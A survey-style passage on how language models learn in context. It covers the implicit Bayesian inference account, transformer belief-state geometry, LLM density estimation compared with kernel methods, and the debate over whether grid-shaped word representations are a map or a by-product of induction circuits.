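Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning infers a hidden variable. They treat the training text as a very large mixture. Each document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as "short biography", that governs its statistics. An ideal predictor for this mixture would continue a prompt according to

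$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\;d\theta$$

The second factor is a responsibility for the whole prompt, as in the regression mixtures of Pathak and colleagues. In the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", each example raises the probability of a concept in which nationalities follow names, which makes "Polish" a likely next word.

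Each concept is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and each state produces words with its own probabilities. Prompts fit this model badly, because biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The main theorem gives a condition under which inference survives such jumps. As the number of examples grows, the weight of a wrong concept $\theta$ relative to the right one, $\theta^*$, goes to zero if

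$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence from the $k$ tokens of one example, and the right side bounds the harm from unnatural starts and separators. With ten equally likely starting states, $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is $\log 10\approx2.3$. If each token contributes 0.3 and the separators do no harm, an example needs at least eight tokens. With eight, the left side exceeds the right by about 0.1 per example, so 50 examples typically reduce the wrong concept's relative weight to below 1 per cent.

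The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept occurs in the training distribution and that the language model fits this distribution exactly. It is therefore a result about the statistics of text and does not involve attention.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or random transitions, and when the prompts used concepts absent from the training text. With a vocabulary of 50 and 64 examples of ten tokens each, the largest transformer reached 85 per cent accuracy and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, reached 96 per cent, although the LSTM had a slightly higher loss on held-out training text. So networks that fit the training text almost equally well can differ a good deal in how well they learn from a prompt, and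 an analysis that assumes an exact fit misses this difference.

Later theory made weaker assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an analysis that bounds the in-context error by $\log(N)/\tau$ for a mixture of $N$ components and a context of length $\tau$. With a million components and a context of length 1,400, the bound is about 0.01. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models and aims to unify it with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations.

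A harder objection is that the account is too flexible. Nobody can list the concepts in real training text, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test whether a given concept is present. If a language model succeeds at a new task, a defender of the account can always suppose that some broader concept covered it. The formula also describes only the outputs of an ideal predictor, so many different computations could fit it.

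In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) intervened in the activations of Gemma-2 2B, a small pre-trained model from Google, on five tasks with input-output examples. They found that the lower layers represent each example in the context of the ones before it, and the higher layers combine these representations into information about the task. Because the findings come from interventions, they are evidence about what causes the model's output. They are consistent with the model pooling evidence about a hidden concept, but the pooling need not follow Bayes' rule.

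### Beliefs about a changing hidden state

When the hidden state can change, an ideal predictor has to keep revising its probabilities. Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and swaps coins with probability 0.1 after each toss. Starting from even odds, one head raises the probability that the first coin is in use to 0.8. The possible swap lowers it to 0.74, and a second head raises it to 0.92. These probabilities are the belief state. Without swaps, the belief state would be each coin's responsibility for the whole sequence, as in a mixture with one hidden choice per prompt.

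Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on data from hidden Markov models. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one process the possible beliefs form a fractal. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. A linear projection of the final residual stream closely reproduced the fractal.

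The projection recovers the beliefs, but a network that predicts well would often have to contain this information anyway. For the coins, the probability of heads is $0.2+0.6b$, where $b$ is the belief in the first coin, so the prediction determines the belief. A projection alone can't show whether the network computed the belief first and predicted from it. These transformers were also trained on the process itself, unlike a language model given new data in a prompt.

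### Estimating a density from digits

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*, prompted pre-trained models with two-digit numbers separated by commas, without labels or instructions. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two of Google's Gemma, and Mistral 7B. After $n$ numbers, the model assigns probabilities to the ten possible first digits of the next number and, for each of those, to the ten possible second digits. Multiplying each first-digit probability by the corresponding second-digit probabilities gives an estimated density $\hat p_n$ with 100 bins.

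They tracked this estimate over 200 samples, by which point LLaMA-2's accuracy had usually levelled off. To compare estimates they used the Hellinger distance,

$$D^2(p,q)=\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2dx$$

and drew each model's sequence of estimates as a path in a plane that preserves about 90 per cent of the variation in these distances. For Gaussian and uniform targets, the paths start near a uniform density and approach the true one. They run between the paths of two classical methods, and closer to that of kernel density estimation:

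$$\hat p_h(x)=\frac1{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right)$$

This method places a bump $K$ of width $h$ on every sample $X_i$ and averages the bumps. In the standard theory, $h$ shrinks as $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the width takes 32 times as much data. The other classical method is a histogram that starts with one imaginary sample in each of the 100 bins. After 200 real samples, it still spreads a third of its probability evenly across the bins, which is why it improves slowly.

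LLaMA-2 estimated narrow target distributions more accurately than kernel density estimation did. But the kernel density estimator used the same kernel widths for every target, and the width is usually scaled to the spread of the data. Scaling it here would have made the comparison fairer and probably narrowed the gap.

To describe the models' behaviour more closely, Liu and colleagues let the kernel change shape as well as width:

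$$K_s(x)\propto e^{-|b(s)\,x|^s}$$

Here $b(s)$ keeps the kernel's variance at 1. The kernel is Gaussian at $s=2$ and has a sharper peak and longer tails for smaller $s$. The fit at each $n$ uses the $h$ and $s$ that best match the language model's estimate. For LLaMA-2 13B on a narrow Gaussian, the fitted width $h$ fell much faster than $n^{-1/5}$, and $s$ rose from about 0.1 to about 1.

Half of a Gaussian kernel lies within 0.67 standard deviations of its centre, whereas at $s=0.1$ half lies within 0.0015. So early in the prompt, the fitted estimator mostly predicts exact repeats of earlier numbers and spreads a little probability over all others, and it generalises to nearby numbers only later.

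The match is close, and it also holds for irregular, randomly generated densities. Liu and colleagues stress that the estimator has only two parameters, but they refit both at every context length, which gives 400 adjustable values over 200 samples. Still, the same procedure fails to imitate the histogram, so it isn't flexible enough to fit every density estimator.

They suggest a mechanism based on induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of the tokens that followed. A "dispersive" induction head would also raise the probability of numbers similar to those tokens. This is a conjecture, because all their evidence comes from the models' outputs.

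A density estimate can be perfect without representing the mixture's components. A kernel estimate from 200 samples of a two-component mixture is a sum of 200 bumps, with no component means, mixing weights or assignments. When the components overlap, the mixture may hardly differ from a single Gaussian. The table compares an equal mixture of unit-variance Gaussians at $-0.5$ and $0.5$ with one Gaussian of variance 1.25.

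| $x$ | Density of the mixture | Density of the single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.352 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

On data from the mixture, the correct model's log-likelihood is higher by only about 0.00014 per sample, or 0.03 over 200 samples. A language model could so predict these numbers almost optimally whether it represented one source, two sources or none. When the components are well separated, the density has two peaks, but labelling the points still takes another step, such as mean-shift, which moves each point uphill on a kernel density estimate.

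### Familiar words on an unfamiliar grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report clearer signs of structure inside pre-trained models. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk on the grid, a sequence in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. They averaged each word's activations over the most recent part of the walk, usually 50 tokens, and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the context grew to hundreds of words, the averages from the deeper layers came to form a grid.

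Rings and hexagonal grids gave similar results, as did two other Llama models and two Gemma models. But strong prior meanings persisted. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the first two components still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

They measured the fit to the graph with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

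where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that neighbours have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's probability for valid next words began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first finds the structure and then uses it.

Park and colleagues also proved that if activations minimise this energy without collapsing to a point, their principal components are the eigenvectors used to draw graphs in the plane. Spectral clustering uses the same kind of eigenvectors. In a graph made of separate pieces, the lowest-energy solutions only identify the pieces. The paper calls these solutions uninformative about the graph's structure, but they would be the answer to a clustering problem. The main experiments don't test this case because they use connected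 graphs.

In an appendix, Park and colleagues report a preliminary causal test. They took the activation of the last word in the walk and changed its leading principal components to match the average for another word. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word:

| Intervention | Ring | Square grid | Hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
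| Match three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| No change | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

These components clearly affect the output, although Park and colleagues say that they don't fully explain it. The test also doesn't show what they contribute. Each of the 16 words has its own position on the grid, so a position also identifies a word. Moving "apple" to the position of "sand" may make the model treat the word as "sand" and recall what followed "sand" earlier, without using the grid as a map.

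Park and colleagues had considered recall as an explanation and rejected it. On a 25-word grid, the probability that the current word has appeared before is $1-(24/25)^{100}$, or 98 per cent, after 100 words, so a model with perfect recall should do well by then. Llama's accuracy rises much later. But this rules out only perfect recall after one or two occurrences. A model that needs many repetitions to recall a pair reliably would also improve slowly.

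### A map or a by-product

Arditi (2026) reproduced the grid in Llama-3.1-8B and argued, in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, that recall from the context is enough to explain it. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the next position, and induction heads use that information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Every recalled word is a valid next step because consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid.

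Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero. The model has 1,024 heads, and its normal accuracy after about 1,000 words is roughly 0.90.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | remains |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
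| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | breaks up |

Removing the induction heads leaves the grid intact but cuts accuracy by more than half, so the grid alone can't produce good predictions. The grid could still be useful. Showing that it isn't would require an experiment that destroys the grid without reducing accuracy, and removing the previous-token heads destroys both.

Arditi also explains where the grid could come from. Each word's activation picks up part of the previous word's, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's activation becomes a blend of the word and its neighbours. In a toy model, he gave each word a random vector $e_i$ with 4,096 entries and mixed it once with its neighbours $\mathcal N(i)$:

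$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}e_j$$

The random vectors had no visible structure, but after this single step their principal components showed the grid.

A ring of ten words shows why this works. If a pattern completes $m$ cycles around the ring, mixing multiplies its variance by $(1+\cos(2\pi m/10))^2$. The variance of the two one-cycle patterns, which are the coordinates of a circle, grows by a factor of 3.3. The variance of the two-cycle patterns grows by a factor of 1.7, and the pattern that alternates from word to word vanishes. The circle then accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance, so it fills the first two components without any search for a low-energy arrangement.

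Arditi points out some gaps. Unlike the toy model, real attention heads transform the previous token's activation before adding it. Previous-token heads also work from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words. Ransome replicates the main finding in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* and tries to reconcile the two accounts.

A walk that never uses one of the grid's connections could help to show whether a model predicts from a map of the grid or only recalls pairs from the walk. Only a model that uses a map should give the neighbour across that connection some extra probability.

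### Using the structure in a new task

Lepori and colleagues used grids and lines of 16 or 25 words and found similar geometry in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in the open model OLMo 2 13B. For some combinations of model and graph, the geometry appeared early and later faded. The researchers then tested whether the models could use it.

One experiment placed the walk either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Models reliably continued a walk in their reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, where several formatting tokens separated the last word from the answer. Longer walks didn't help. The structure was about equally clear in the activations in both cases. Induction circuits would explain the difference, because they look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and after the formatting tokens the current token is no longer a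 word from the walk.

In the second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two places below it, and models had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, they reached about 40 per cent accuracy for rules of one or two steps. For one step, naming a random neighbour from the walk would score 33 per cent. For two steps, guessing could also score 33 per cent, because the prompt contained six of the eight possible examples and so left only three unused words apart from the query, including the answer.

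When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75 per cent, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. The structure was weaker in the activations for the rule examples than in the activations for the walk. Arditi's account predicts this, because the words before each item in the examples are not its neighbours on the grid, as they were in the walk.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. They base this on finding readable structure in the representations alongside poor performance, but they did not intervene on the structure itself. The conclusion may not extend to every prompt that changes a word's meaning. Arditi cites work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in the prompt did override a word's usual meaning in the model's behaviour.

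Models that reason in writing before they answer could instead work out the grid in words. Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, using walks of 1,500 words. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models performed almost perfectly when the prompt included the coordinates, so their difficulty was recovering the grid from the walk. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. That was enough for the description to be graded correct, so a correct description didn't show that the model could place any of the words on the grid.
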